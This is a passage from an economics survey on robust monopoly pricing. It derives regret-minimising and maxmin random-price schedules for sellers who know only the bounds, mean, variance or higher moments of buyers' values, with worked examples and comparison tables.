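The regret rule keeps the lowest possible value from determining the whole price schedule, but it gives the highest possible value a great deal of influence. If values lie between 1 and h, with h at least e, the argument above gives prices between h/e and h and a largest regret of h/e. With h = 10, the lowest price is 3.68. If all the buyers turn out to have value 3, the seller earns nothing, although a price of 1 would always have earned 1. For this reason, Hartline lists the minimum revenue of the regret schedule as zero. He also objects that the largest regret grows without limit as the scale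 of values grows, and he prefers the ratio rule when the scale is unknown.

Setting the upper bound on buyers' values too high can greatly reduce profit, even though the bound is correct. Suppose values are uniform on [0,1], but the seller is sure only that they are below 2. Compared with using a bound of 1, every price doubles, the lowest becomes 0.736, and her expected profit falls from 0.200 to 0.035. The schedule suits a seller with good reason to name a highest value, such as the price of a close substitute. A seller with some estimate of demand can instead minimise regret over distributions near that estimate, as *Robust Monopoly Pricing* does, so the top of the range matters less.

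### Comparing the seller with someone who knows more

Measuring regret against the profit from charging every buyer exactly his value may seem too strict, since no menu can do that. A milder benchmark is the most profit a seller could earn knowing the distribution of values but not the individual buyer's value.

Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2022) note in *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design* that, with one buyer and only a known range, it makes no difference whether the seller measures regret against what she could earn if she knew the buyer's value or if she knew only the distribution of values. The second benchmark never gives a larger regret for any distribution. But if every buyer has the same value v, knowing the distribution means knowing v, so both benchmarks give the same regret. Any menu's largest regret comes from a distribution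 of this kind, so it is the same under both. This argument requires the seller to regard every such distribution as possible, so it fails if she knows the mean, which only one of them can match.

### When an extra option changes the choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose the seller must choose one price from a list, without randomising, and the buyer's value is 0.4, 0.7 or 1. Her regret is the revenue she loses compared with the best price on the list for that buyer. If the list contains 0.4 and 0.7, a price of 0.4 loses at most 0.3, while a price of 0.7 loses 0.4 when the buyer's value is 0.4, so she charges 0.4. If a price of 1 is added to the list, the most she can lose is 0.6 with a price of 0.4, 0.4 with a price of 0.7 and 0.7 with a price of 1, so she charges 0.7 instead.

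*Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example in which a player is indifferent between three actions, but strictly prefers one of the remaining two when the other is removed. It draws the formal consequence that no fixed ranking of the options can describe how a regret minimiser behaves. Maxmin choices, by contrast, always come from such a ranking.

How serious this is depends on what regret is measured against. If the seller in the example always measured it against the buyer's full value, she would charge 0.7 from either list, and no added price could reverse her ranking. But with the shorter list, she would then regret not charging a price of 1, which was never available. A seller who can post any price does not face this dilemma. The best price for a buyer with value v is v itself, so the best available price already captures the buyer's full value, and a new menu cannot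 improve on it. The objection therefore has little force in Bergemann and Schlag's problem, but it matters if a regulator caps prices or a shop must choose from a short list.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, characterises several versions of the minimax regret rule by the principles of choice they satisfy, and treats the reversals as evidence of ambiguity. Somebody with a single probability distribution in mind never shows them, because minimising expected regret is then the same as maximising expected profit. Stoye replaces the requirement that extra options never matter with a weaker one, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) restates. Extra options must not change the choice among the old ones if, in every possible state, some old option is at least as good as the new ones. In the pricing example, 0.5 is never the best price for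 any of the three buyers, so adding it to 0.4 and 0.7 must not change the seller's choice, and the seller still charges 0.4. Adding a price of 1 may change the choice, because 1 is strictly the best price for a buyer with value 1.

The maxmin rule satisfies the independence condition of expected utility only for mixtures with a sure outcome. According to *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013), Stoye's principles for minimax regret include the condition without that restriction, in a version that lets the set of available options change along with the mixture.

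Suppose a buyer has value 1 or 1.8, and the seller must pick a single price. Charging 1 earns 1 for certain, while charging 1.8 earns 1.8 if the value is 1.8 and nothing otherwise. Under both the maxmin and minimax-regret rules, she charges 1. Now suppose she also receives a subsidy of 3 if the buyer's value is 1, whatever price she sets. Charging 1 then brings in 4 if the value is 1 and 1 if it is 1.8, while charging 1.8 brings in 3 or 1.8, so she switches to 1.8 under the maxmin rule. Regret does not change, because the subsidy adds the same amount to her income and to the most she could have earned had she known the value. It seems odd for a subsidy that does not depend on the price to change the price she sets, so this example favours the regret rule.

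### More buyers and more goods

Bergemann and Schlag extend their policy to many buyers and many qualities. If the seller has enough units for everyone, she can offer each buyer the same schedule, and her regret is at most 1/e per buyer. She can't lower this bound by using one buyer's behaviour to set another's price, because the buyers' values may be independent draws from the equal-revenue distribution, in which case one buyer's choice gives no information about another's value.

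When the seller has a single unit, competition among several bidders lowers her largest regret. Anunrojwong and colleagues find that the best mechanism is a second-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid) with a random reserve price, below which she does not sell. With a single bidder, this is the random posted price. They measure regret against the highest value among the bidders. For values in [0,1] drawn independently from the same unknown distribution, the largest regret falls from 0.368 with one bidder to 0.324 with two, 0.298 with five and 0.290 with ten.

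The largest regret never falls below about 0.28, however many bidders there are, because the worst-case distribution can differ for each number of bidders, which limits the value of competition. It is still at least 0.135 when regret is measured against a seller who knows the distribution. The same auction remains the best one if bidders' values tend to be high or low together in certain standard ways. If any joint distribution is possible, competition does not help, because in the worst case only one bidder has a value worth serving, and the largest regret is again 0.368.

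Knowing the lowest value changes the auction more than it changes the posted price. Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023), in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, show that when the lowest value is close enough to the highest, the seller should stop using reserve prices, because refusing to sell is then a large risk for a small gain. Instead, she draws a random threshold. If the highest bid is above it, the highest bidder wins, and if not, she sells the good to a bidder chosen at random. She always makes a sale, but bidders with high values pay less than they would with a reserve price, since a low bid now has some chance of winning. For intermediate lowest values, the best mechanism randomises between this auction and one with a reserve price.

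*Robust Multidimensional Pricing*, by Koçyiğit, Rujeerapaiboon and Kuhn, considers a seller with several goods and one buyer, who values a bundle at the sum of its parts. The seller knows only the highest possible value of each good. Sellers who know the distribution of values often gain by offering bundles, and the best menu can be extremely complicated. A seller who minimises regret should instead sell each good separately at its own random price. In the worst case, the values of all the goods rise and fall together, so there are no buyers who care little for one good and a lot for another, and those are the buyers who make bundling profitable.

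## What can the seller guarantee when she also knows the average value?

When values can be as low as zero, a seller who knows only the range cannot guarantee any profit, because every buyer might have value 0. If she also knows that the average value is k > 0, she can guarantee a positive profit, because some buyers must be willing to pay something. In 2015, Carrasco and colleagues and Kos and Messner each worked out how much she can guarantee when she sells an indivisible good that costs her nothing and values lie between 0 and 1. The two groups then published a joint paper, *Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues, 2018), which covers sellers who know any number of moments.

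### Why profit should be linear in the value

For any menu, let T(v) be the payment from a buyer with value v, which is also the seller's profit from that buyer. The worst case for the seller is the distribution with the lowest average of T(v), given that the shares of buyers add up to 1 and the average value is k. Each of these two constraints has a shadow price, the rate at which the lowest average profit changes as the required total or mean changes. Let s be the shadow price of the mean and λ that of the total.

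When nature places a buyer at value v, the seller's profit rises by T(v). The constraint on the average value subtracts sv from this, since the buyer raises the average, and the constraint on the total mass of buyers adds λ, since the buyer uses up part of it. The result, T(v) − sv + λ, cannot be negative at any v, because nature would then keep moving buyers there, and it must be zero wherever nature places buyers.

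On a graph, this means that the line sv − λ never rises above the profit curve and touches it at the values nature uses. Expected profit is then at least sk − λ under any distribution with mean k, and exactly sk − λ under one that also puts all its weight on the points of contact. A menu's guarantee is therefore the greatest height at k of any straight line that never rises above its profit curve.

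Profit above the line does nothing for the guarantee, and it uses up resources. To collect T(v) from each buyer, a random price needs a total probability of T(1) + ∫₀¹ T(v)/v² dv, the expression derived earlier for the regret schedule. Collecting less from any group of buyers lowers this total, and the seller can use the probability she saves to make the line steeper. The best menu therefore has no profit above the line, except at values so low that the line is below zero:

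T(v) = s(v − a) for v above a, and zero below, where a = λ/s.

If the seller's profit is a straight-line function of the buyer's value, her expected profit depends only on the average value, which she knows. If profit is curved, it also depends on how values are distributed around that average. Where profit curves upwards, the worst case for her is buyers gathered at the average, and where it curves downwards, it is buyers spread towards the ends of the range.

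When the seller knows the average value, her profit is linear in the buyer's value. Carrasco and colleagues show that if she instead knew the average of some other increasing function of the value, her profit would be linear in that function. A similar hedge appears in *Uncharted Waters* (Zhang, 2026), where the seller of a new product knows only the range and average of what the buyer's best alternative is worth. When buyers can easily compare alternatives, she does best to give them information that spreads their impressions of the product evenly, because the chance of a sale then depends on the alternatives only through their average.

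### The schedule and its guarantee

To make payments rise along the line s(v − a), the seller draws her price with density s/p between a and 1. This uses up a total probability of s·ln(1/a), which cannot exceed 1, so the steepest possible slope is s = 1/ln(1/a). The guarantee is the height of the line at k:

s(k − a) = (k − a)/ln(1/a).

A higher a makes the line steeper but leaves out more buyers at the bottom. The derivative is zero when a(1 − ln a) = k, and there is exactly one such a below k. Call it τ. (The proof in Carrasco and colleagues' 2015 paper prints 1 in place of k here, which would put the lowest price at 1. Their proposition has the correct equation.) Since k − τ = τ·ln(1/τ), the guarantee simplifies to τ itself, and the chance that a buyer gets the good is

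q(v) = 1 − ln v / ln τ for v between τ and 1, and zero for v below τ.

For a mean of 1/2, τ is about 0.187 and the slope s is 0.596. The seller draws a price p between 0.187 and 1 with density 0.596/p, and her expected profit is at least 0.187 under every distribution with that mean. A buyer with value 1/2 gets the good with probability 0.587 and pays 0.187 on average. In their text, Kos and Messner give the expected profit as the slope times the mean, which leaves out the constant −sτ and would give 0.298 here.

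The seller charges (τ^(1−q) − τ)/ln(1/τ) for a share q of the good, so the marginal price rises from τ to 1 as q rises from 0 to 1. With a mean of 1/2, half the good costs 0.146 and the whole good 0.485, compared with 0.239 and 0.632 on the regret-minimising tariff.

The slope is also the rate at which the guarantee rises with the mean, so raising the mean from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the guarantee by about 0.006. Because payments never fall as values rise, a seller who knows only that the mean is *at least* 1/2 posts the same schedule and has the same guarantee. Kos and Messner let the mean lie anywhere in an interval, but the upper end turns out to be irrelevant.

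### Why no other menu guarantees as much

Nature again replies with an equal-revenue distribution. The one that starts at a has mean a(1 − ln a), and setting this equal to k gives the same equation, so a = τ. No price earns more than τ under this distribution, so no menu can guarantee more than τ. When the mean is 1/2, about 19 percent of buyers have value 1 and half have values below 0.373.

Kos and Messner derive the seller's price density h by requiring nature to be indifferent among certain two-value distributions with mean k, which pair each value below k with 1 and each value above k with τ. If one of these pairs gave the seller less profit than the others, nature would prefer it to the equal-revenue distribution. All the pairs must therefore yield the same profit, which requires h(p) + p·h′(p) = 0, so h must be a multiple of 1/p.

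The seller's strategy and nature's distribution at the saddle point are both unique. Nature's distribution must limit the seller's revenue to at most τ at every price. Of the distributions that do this, the equal-revenue one has mean k, and all the others have lower means.

The seller's optimal menu is unique. Suppose another menu also guarantees τ. Its profit curve lies above some line s(v − a) that has height τ at k. Since (k − a)/ln(1/a) reaches τ only when a = τ, this must be the same line as before, so the other menu collects at least as much from every buyer as the original. It cannot collect more from any buyer, because the original schedule already uses up all the probability.

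### What a single price gives up

If the seller posts one price p, nature puts as many buyers as it can at p itself, where they just refuse, and the rest at 1 to keep the average at k. The share who buy is (k − p)/(1 − p), so the guarantee is p(k − p)/(1 − p). It is highest when p² − 2p + k = 0, which gives

p = 1 − √(1 − k).

At this price, the share of buyers who buy in the worst case equals p, so the guarantee is p². If the mean is 1/2, the seller charges 0.293 and guarantees 0.086, less than half of what the random price guarantees.

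The single price gives a weak guarantee because it collects 0.293 from every buyer above the price, but the worst-case distribution has no buyers with values between 0.293 and 1. The line under the profit curve runs from zero at the price to 0.293 at the top value, so the profit collected from buyers in between doesn't raise the guarantee. On average, the random price collects less from a buyer with value 1/2 (0.187) and more from a buyer with value 1 (0.485).

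| Mean value | Guarantee with a random price | Average price offered | Best single price | Guarantee with a single price | Share of the guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.252 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.346 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.485 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 0.75 | 0.382 | 0.642 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.776 | 0.684 | 0.468 | 20% |

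Kos and Messner prove that the share lost falls steadily as the mean rises, from all of it at a mean near 0 to none at a mean of 1. When the mean is high, nearly all buyers' values must be close to the top of the range, so one price can serve them all. With a low mean, whatever price the seller sets, almost all buyers could have values just below it.

A few prices recover much of the difference. Van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *Mean-Variance Finite-Menu Pricing*, credit a 2025 paper by Wang with finding the best menu of each size when the seller knows the mean and upper bound. The prices in each menu are equally likely, and each is the same multiple of the one before, as in the few-price versions of the regret schedule. This is because the profit curve is a staircase when there are only a few prices, and the seller wants the foot of every step to lie on the line.

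For a mean of 1/2, the best two prices are 1/4 and 1/2, which guarantee 0.125. With four prices the guarantee rises to 0.152, and with ten to 0.172. For a mean of 3/4, the coin toss between 1/3 and 1/2 described earlier guarantees 0.26, while the best pair, 0.454 and 0.674, guarantees 0.306.

### Profit under distributions that are not the worst

A seller may care about more than the lowest profit. The table compares four policies across distributions that all have a mean of 1/2.

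| Distribution of values | Random price from 0.187 | Single price of 0.293 | Regret schedule, from 0.368 | Single price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 98% at 0.49, the rest at 1 | 0.187 | 0.293 | 0.132 | 0.010 |
| 71% at 0.293, the rest at 1 | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.185 | 0.146 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.242 | 0.146 | 0.316 | 0.250 |
| Equal-revenue from 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
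| Lowest for any distribution with this mean | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0 |

Under uniform values, the random price earns slightly less than the single price, which has the weaker guarantee, and both earn well short of 0.25. The single price collects more only from buyers with values between 0.293 and 0.678, so it does better only if there are enough of them. That may be true of many real markets, so the case for randomising depends on the seller being concerned about the bad distributions.

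Profit varies less under the random price than under the single price. The random price earns exactly 0.187 if no buyer has a value below 0.187, and the most it can earn with this mean is 0.242, when buyers have only the values 0 and 1. The single price of 0.293 can earn anywhere from 0.086 to 0.293.

The regret schedule belongs to the same family and coincides with the known-mean schedule when k = 2/e, or about 0.736, where τ is 1/e and the slope is 1. For a known mean, regret is k minus profit, so the largest regret is k − τ. A seller who minimises regret without knowing the mean has to prepare for the mean at which k − τ is largest. A small rise in k raises τ by 1/ln(1/τ) times as much, so k − τ stops growing when that slope reaches 1. Accordingly, in Hartline's version, where values run up to h, nature's distribution has a mean of 2h/e.

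A seller who knows only the range and minimises regret sets prices as if the average value were 0.736. If the average is 1/2, her prices are too high, and she guarantees 0.132 instead of the 0.187 she could have guaranteed.

### Without an upper bound, the mean is worth nothing

Suppose the seller knows that the mean value is k = 1/2 but knows no upper bound on values. Then a share k/M of buyers might have a very large value M while everyone else has value 0, which keeps the mean at k. The seller earns only from the buyers with value M, so her profit is at most k/M times the average price she charges, and this bound tends to zero as M grows.

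Kos and Messner assume in their proof that the average price is finite, but the conclusion holds without that assumption. The seller's profit is k·T(M)/M, and any particular price becomes negligible relative to M as M grows, so T(M)/M shrinks to zero under every menu. Carrasco and colleagues repeat the result in the joint paper that the first moment alone guarantees no positive revenue.

As the upper bound on values rises, the seller's guarantee falls slowly with a random price and quickly with a single price. If values have mean k and can be as high as h, the guarantee is h times what it would be for a mean of k/h on the range from 0 to 1. With a mean of 1/2, raising the bound from 1 to 2, 10 and 100 lowers the random-price guarantee from 0.187 to 0.135, 0.087 and 0.059, and the single-price guarantee from 0.086 to 0.036, 0.006 and 0.0006. The random-price guarantee shrinks roughly with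 the logarithm of the bound, and the single-price guarantee shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the bound itself. In relative terms, randomising therefore helps most when the seller knows only a very loose upper bound.

Better information about the distribution would not always let the seller earn much of the average value. If she knew that a few buyers had value M and the rest had value 0, she would charge M and earn the full average value. But if values follow the equal-revenue distribution with mean 1/2 and a highest value of 100, no price earns more than 0.059, even if she knows the distribution exactly.

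A known variance also prevents nature from hiding the average in a few extreme buyers, and can replace the upper bound.

### How a seller could know the mean and nothing else

The average value is hard to estimate from sparse data because sales records show whether a buyer accepted a price, not the most he would have paid. The average value equals the area under the demand curve from a price of 0 to the highest value, so estimating it requires either observations at prices across that range or an assumption about the shape of demand. A seller who has either one knows much more than the average value.

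Carroll offers the more convincing explanation that the buyer may learn more about the good before deciding whether to buy. His value is then his revised expectation. Good news and bad news must balance, so whatever kind of information he gets, his revised expectation still averages k, which is what both sides expected at the start.

Wolitzky (2016), in *Mechanism design with maxmin agents*, uses the same reasoning for trade between a buyer and a seller who each know only the range and average of the other's valuation. He also specifies that for every distribution with the right mean to be possible, the good's final worth must be certain to lie at one end of the range or the other, like a spare part that will either fit or be useless. If the part is equally likely to fit or not, a buyer who learns nothing values it at 1/2, one who learns everything values it at 0 or 1, and one with partial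 information can have any value in between.

If the final worth can take intermediate values, learning cannot spread the buyer's expectation more widely than the final worth itself. Suppose the final worth is uniform on [0,1]. Only Nature's equal-revenue distribution holds the seller to 0.187, and it puts 19 percent of buyers at exactly 1, which no amount of learning could produce. The seller can therefore guarantee somewhat more than 0.187 with a different schedule.

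On this reading, the seller's profit is zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, like the payoff of a call option, which is worth more when the underlying price is more volatile. More research by the buyer therefore never lowers her expected profit. With a mean of 1/2, she earns 0.187 if he learns nothing and 0.242 if he learns whether the good is worth 0 or 1. With the single price of 0.293, the same research would cut her profit from 0.293 to 0.146.

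This interpretation assumes that the buyer can wait to learn more before deciding. If the seller could make him decide before he learnt anything, she would charge 1/2 for the whole good and take the entire expected surplus. The guarantee of 0.187 applies to sellers whose customers can try the product, read reviews or have an inspection done before buying. Carroll's version is more general because buyers may start with different expectations, whose distribution the seller knows. Carrasco and colleagues treat the special case in which all buyers start with the same expectation.

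### More goods, more periods and more buyers

Suppose the seller has M goods and one buyer, who values each good between 0 and 1, with the same mean k for each. Selling each good separately at its own random price guarantees her τ per good, however the values are related, because each guarantee depends only on that good's mean. She cannot guarantee more than Mτ in total, because the buyer may value every good at the same v, drawn from the equal-revenue distribution. The goods then amount to one good worth Mv, from which she can expect at most Mτ.

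Selling everything as a bundle does equally well. The average of the buyer's M values also lies between 0 and 1 and has mean k, so applying the one-good schedule to that average guarantees τ per good. Carrasco and colleagues conclude that full separation and full bundling are both optimal.

The tie depends on equal means. With two goods whose means are 1/4 and 3/4, separate sale guarantees 0.068 + 0.382 = 0.450, while the bundle guarantees only 0.373, the same as for two goods with means of 1/2. Hartline cites Carroll's 2017 result that a seller who knows how each good's value is distributed, but not how the values are related, maximises her guarantee by selling separately. Applied to goods that each have their own equal-revenue distribution, this result implies that no menu can guarantee more than the sum of the separate guarantees, so separate sale is still optimal.

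Repeated sales are harder to analyse because the buyer's best reply to a long-term offer depends on how he expects his value to change, so the seller can no longer assume that he will report truthfully whatever the distribution. Carrasco and colleagues assume that the buyer's expected value next period always equals his value today, as it would if he were gradually learning, and that the seller thinks the buyer's value might never change.

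Under these assumptions, the best policy is to repeat the one-period schedule. If the buyer and seller both discount each period by a factor δ, the guarantee over T periods is τ(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1)). Repetition guarantees τ in every period because the mean never changes. No policy can guarantee more, because the buyer's value might be drawn once from the equal-revenue distribution and then stay fixed. In that case, the seller gains nothing by basing prices on his past purchases, since he anticipates this and buys accordingly.

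Competition between buyers changes the advice more than extra goods or periods do. With one buyer, the best single price is above cost. *Distributionally Robust Pricing in Independent Private Value Auctions* (Suzdaltsev, 2020) keeps the known mean and upper bound but assumes at least two bidders, with values drawn independently from the same distribution. A reserve price equal to the seller's cost is then among those with the highest guarantee. If the good costs her nothing, she can do without a reserve price and rely on the bidders to push the price up.

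## What do the variance and higher moments add?

Without an upper bound on values, a seller who knows only the mean k cannot guarantee herself any profit, because a few buyers may have an enormous value M and the rest a value of 0. The variance of such a distribution is k(M − k), which grows with M, so knowing that the variance is at most σ² lets her rule out the worst cases. Kos and Messner work out her best schedule in this setting for the indivisible good with no cost.

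### Capping the variance instead of the values

With a known mean, the seller's profit had to stay above a straight line, sv − λ, where s and λ are the shadow prices of the mean and of the total mass of buyers. A cap on the variance is also a cap on the average of v², which can be at most k² + σ². Let w be its shadow price. A buyer with a high value now uses up some of nature's allowance, so the condition becomes

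T(v) ≥ sv − λ − wv², with equality wherever nature places buyers.

The line has become a parabola. It crosses zero at some value τ, rises to a peak at τ̄ = s/(2w) and then falls. Payments cannot fall as values rise, so the best schedule collects nothing below τ, follows the parabola from τ to τ̄, and stays flat after that. The slope of T at v is v times the price density, which gives

g(p) = s(1/p − 1/τ̄) for p between τ and τ̄, and zero elsewhere.

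This is the density a/p + b in Kos and Messner's notation, with b negative, and it falls to zero at τ̄. If it were still positive there, payments would abruptly stop rising while the parabola kept going up, and nature would gain by putting buyers just above τ̄. The probabilities add up to 1 when s = 1/(ln(τ̄/τ) − 1 + τ/τ̄).

Nature replies with an equal-revenue distribution that starts at τ and stops at τ̄, where it places the remaining share τ/τ̄ of buyers. Its mean is τ(1 + ln(τ̄/τ)) and its average square is τ(2τ̄ − τ). Matching these to what the seller knows gives two equations, which have exactly one solution:

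τ(1 + ln(τ̄/τ)) = k

τ(2τ̄ − τ) = k² + σ².

The guarantee is τ. No price earns more than τ under nature's distribution, so no menu can guarantee more. The seller's schedule does guarantee it, because her profit is never below the parabola, and the average of a parabola depends only on the mean and variance. That average is τ when the variance is σ², and higher when it is smaller. (The formula that Kos and Messner print for expected profit again leaves out a constant. With a variance of 1/12, it would give 0.396 instead of 0.190.)

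Kos and Messner derive the same density by requiring the seller's profit to be equal across a family of three-value distributions with the given mean and variance. They also show that no other schedule has the same guarantee.

| Largest possible variance, mean 1/2 | Lowest price, also the guarantee | Highest price | Guarantee as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.449 | 0.503 | 90% |
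| 0.01 | 0.303 | 0.581 | 61% |
| 0.04 | 0.229 | 0.748 | 46% |
| 1/12 | 0.190 | 0.973 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 0.139 | 1.869 | 28% |

Even a little dispersion in buyers' values noticeably lowers the revenue the seller can guarantee. With a variance of 0.0001, the standard deviation is 0.01, or 2 percent of the mean, yet she can guarantee only 90 percent of the mean. For small variances, the share she loses is roughly the cube root of 3σ²/k², so the loss halves only when the variance falls to an eighth.

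A variance of 1/12, the variance of the uniform distribution on [0,1], gives the seller a guarantee of 0.190. That is barely more than the 0.187 she gets from knowing that values stop at 1. Knowing this upper bound as well as the variance adds nothing, because the worst-case distribution for that variance already stops at 0.973. In general, if she knows both an upper bound and a cap on the variance, her guarantee is the larger of the two she would get from each alone.

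### The same guarantee from different prices

When τ̄ equals the upper bound, Nature's distribution, the guarantee and the range of prices are the same under both kinds of information. With a mean of 1/2 and an upper bound of 1, this happens at a variance of about 0.0885.

The price densities still differ. A seller who knows the upper bound uses 0.596/p, and a seller who knows the variance uses 1.156(1/p − 1), which puts more weight on low prices. The seller who knows the variance offers an average price of 0.382 instead of 0.485, and sells to a buyer with value 1/2 with probability 0.777 instead of 0.587. Kos and Messner prove that the variance schedule always has the lower prices, and suggest that an observer could use this to tell which information a seller has.

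| Distribution of values, mean 1/2 | Schedule for an upper bound of 1 | Schedule for a variance of at most 0.0885 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1/2 | 0.187 | 0.238 |
| Uniform on [0,1] | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| Equal-revenue from 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.187 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.242 | 0.191 |

Payments under the variance schedule rise more slowly at higher values, so it does best when buyers are alike. The upper-bound schedule is a straight line above its lowest price, and it earns more when buyers are spread out enough that some have values below that price. A seller who knows both facts can post either schedule, or any mixture, without changing her guarantee. If she suspects that buyers are more alike than her cap requires, she should prefer the variance schedule.

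### Any number of moments

Kos and Messner left higher moments for later work, and the joint paper by Carrasco and colleagues gives the general result. When the seller knows the first N moments, the payment function in her best menu is the "non-negative monotonic hull" of a polynomial P of degree N. This hull is the lowest function that is never below P, never negative and never decreasing. A buyer with value v therefore pays the maximum of P over values up to v, or nothing if P is not positive anywhere in that range.

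The reason is the same as before. Each moment the seller knows is a constraint on nature and has its own shadow price, so the condition on profit becomes T(v) ≥ P(v), where P is a polynomial whose coefficients are the shadow prices. The average of P depends only on the moments she knows. Profit above P does not raise the guarantee, so profit exceeds P only where she cannot avoid it because payments can be neither negative nor decreasing.

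A polynomial of degree N has N + 1 coefficients. The total probability of all the prices must be 1, so fixing N of the coefficients determines the last, and the seller chooses only N numbers. When N = 1, the polynomial is a line, the hull is the known-mean schedule, and she chooses only the lowest price. When N = 2, the polynomial is the parabola above, and she chooses the lowest and highest prices.

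Knowing the third moment can raise the seller's guarantee much more than knowing the variance. For the uniform distribution on [0,1], the first three moments are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The best cubic for a seller who knows these three numbers is zero at 0 and at 0.244 and peaks at 0.884, and she draws her prices from between 0.244 and 0.884. The worst-case distribution places 10.5 percent of buyers at 0 and spreads the rest over an equal-revenue distribution from 0.244 to 0.884. No price earns more than 0.219 against this distribution, so her guarantee is 0.219, compared with 0.190 from two moments and the 0.250 she would earn if she knew that values were uniform.

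The variance adds little here because the worst distribution with a mean of 1/2 on [0,1] has a variance of 0.0885, close to the uniform distribution's 0.0833. But that distribution is lopsided, with many buyers at low values and a cluster at the top, and the third moment measures lopsidedness. The third moment would help less if the market itself were lopsided.

If values have an upper bound, the full list of moments determines the distribution, so in principle a seller who learnt enough moments could price as if she knew the distribution. Without an upper bound, different distributions can share every moment. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, construct families of such distributions whose best prices are very far apart. They show that even a seller who knows every moment and can randomise her price cannot guarantee a nontrivial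 share of what she would earn if she knew the distribution. The variances in their examples must become ever larger relative to the mean, because the guarantee derived above holds when the variance is moderate.

### Knowing that buyers differ a lot

So far the seller has known only that the variance is *at most* some number. If values have no upper bound, knowing the variance exactly doesn't help the seller further. Nature can raise it to the required level by giving a tiny fraction of buyers enormous values, which hardly changes the seller's profit.

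An upper bound on values rules out this trick, and a large variance then helps the seller. On [0,1] with a mean of 1/2, the variance is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only if half the buyers have value 0 and half have value 1. A seller who knew the variance was 1/4 would charge 1 and earn 1/2, the whole surplus.

For any exact variance above 0.0885, nature's difficulty is producing enough spread, so the shadow price of the average square changes sign and the parabola opens upwards. The polynomial theorem then gives T(v) = wv(v − c) for values above some c, and zero below. The seller's price density is w(2 − c/p) between c and 1. Nature puts some buyers at 0 and the rest on an equal-revenue distribution from c to 1. Writing R for the guarantee, the two known moments give

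R(1 + ln(1/c)) = k and R(2 − c) = k² + σ².

With a variance of 0.16, c is 0.374 and the guarantee is 0.252.

| Variance, mean 1/2, values in [0,1] | Random price, variance at most this | Random price, variance exactly this | Best single price, variance exactly this | Guarantee with that single price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.303 | 0.303 | 0.330 | 0.245 |
| 0.04 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.269 | 0.154 |
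| 1/12 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.238 | 0.107 |
| 0.12 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.490 | 0.120 |
| 0.16 | 0.187 | 0.252 | 0.576 | 0.166 |
| 0.20 | 0.187 | 0.307 | 0.684 | 0.234 |

As the variance rises past 0.0885, the guarantee changes smoothly, but the schedule jumps, and its average price goes from 0.382 to 0.619. At exactly 0.0885, both schedules and every mixture of them are equally good.

### When a single price should jump

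Many sellers will not post random prices, and for them the best price changes in a sudden jump. Van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden (2026), in *Distributionally robust monopoly pricing*, find the best single price for a seller who knows the mean, an upper bound and a range for the standard deviation. It is always one of three prices, each corresponding to a different form of the distribution of buyers' values that makes a sale least likely.

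For a low price p, the worst-case distribution puts as many buyers as possible just below p and a second group further up to keep the mean at k. The variance limits how far apart the two groups can be, so by a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at least a share (k − p)²/((k − p)² + σ²) of buyers must have values above p. The best low price is k − x, where x solves x³ + 3σ²x = 2kσ², and it falls as the variance rises. Van Eck and colleagues credit this price to a 2012 paper by Azar and Micali.

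At a high price, the worst case for the seller would put nearly everyone's value just below the price, but the distribution must also have the required variance. The worst-case distribution therefore uses three values: 0, the price and the top value. If the top value is 1, the share who buy is at least (k² + σ² − kp)/(1 − p), and the best high price is 1 − √(1 − k − σ²/k), which rises with the variance. The third candidate is the price from the previous section for a known mean and upper bound, which doesn't depend on the variance.

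If the mean is 1/2 and the variance is known exactly, a seller who posts a single price should lower it from 0.5 to about 0.233 as the variance rises from 0 to about 0.096. She should then jump to 0.445 and raise the price to 1 as the variance rises further. If she knows only a cap on the variance, she should jump from 0.224 to 0.293 when the cap reaches about 0.123, and stay there for higher caps. A cap on the variance therefore helps over a wider range with a single price than with a random price, for which caps above 0.0885 are useless.

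Van Eck and colleagues interpret the jump as a move from a mass market to a niche one, and they also find it for a service with a queue, where customers weigh the price against the expected wait. They mention Tesla's price cuts in 2023 and 2024 as a move in the other direction. But they report that the best price doesn't jump when they fit smooth distributions, such as the truncated normal or gamma, to the same statistics. The jump occurs because the worst-case distribution can split buyers into separate groups, so it is poor evidence that any particular market has such groups.

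The variance is not the only measure of dispersion. The mean absolute deviation, d, is the average distance between a buyer's value and the mean, and outliers affect it less. Roos, Brekelmans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making*, report the best single price for a seller who knows d exactly, a result they credit to van Eijk and van Leeuwaarden. With a mean of 1/2 and an upper bound of 1, the price is

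- (1 − √d)/2 if d is below 1/4;
- 1/2 if d is between 1/4 and 1/3;
- 1 − √((1/2 − d)/(1 − d)) if d is above 1/3.

So the price falls from 1/2 to 1/4, jumps back to 1/2, stays there for a while and then rises towards 1. Charging the mean can be safe here because values above the mean must account for half of d. No buyer's value can exceed the mean by more than 1/2, so at least a share d of buyers have values above it, and the seller earns at least d/2.

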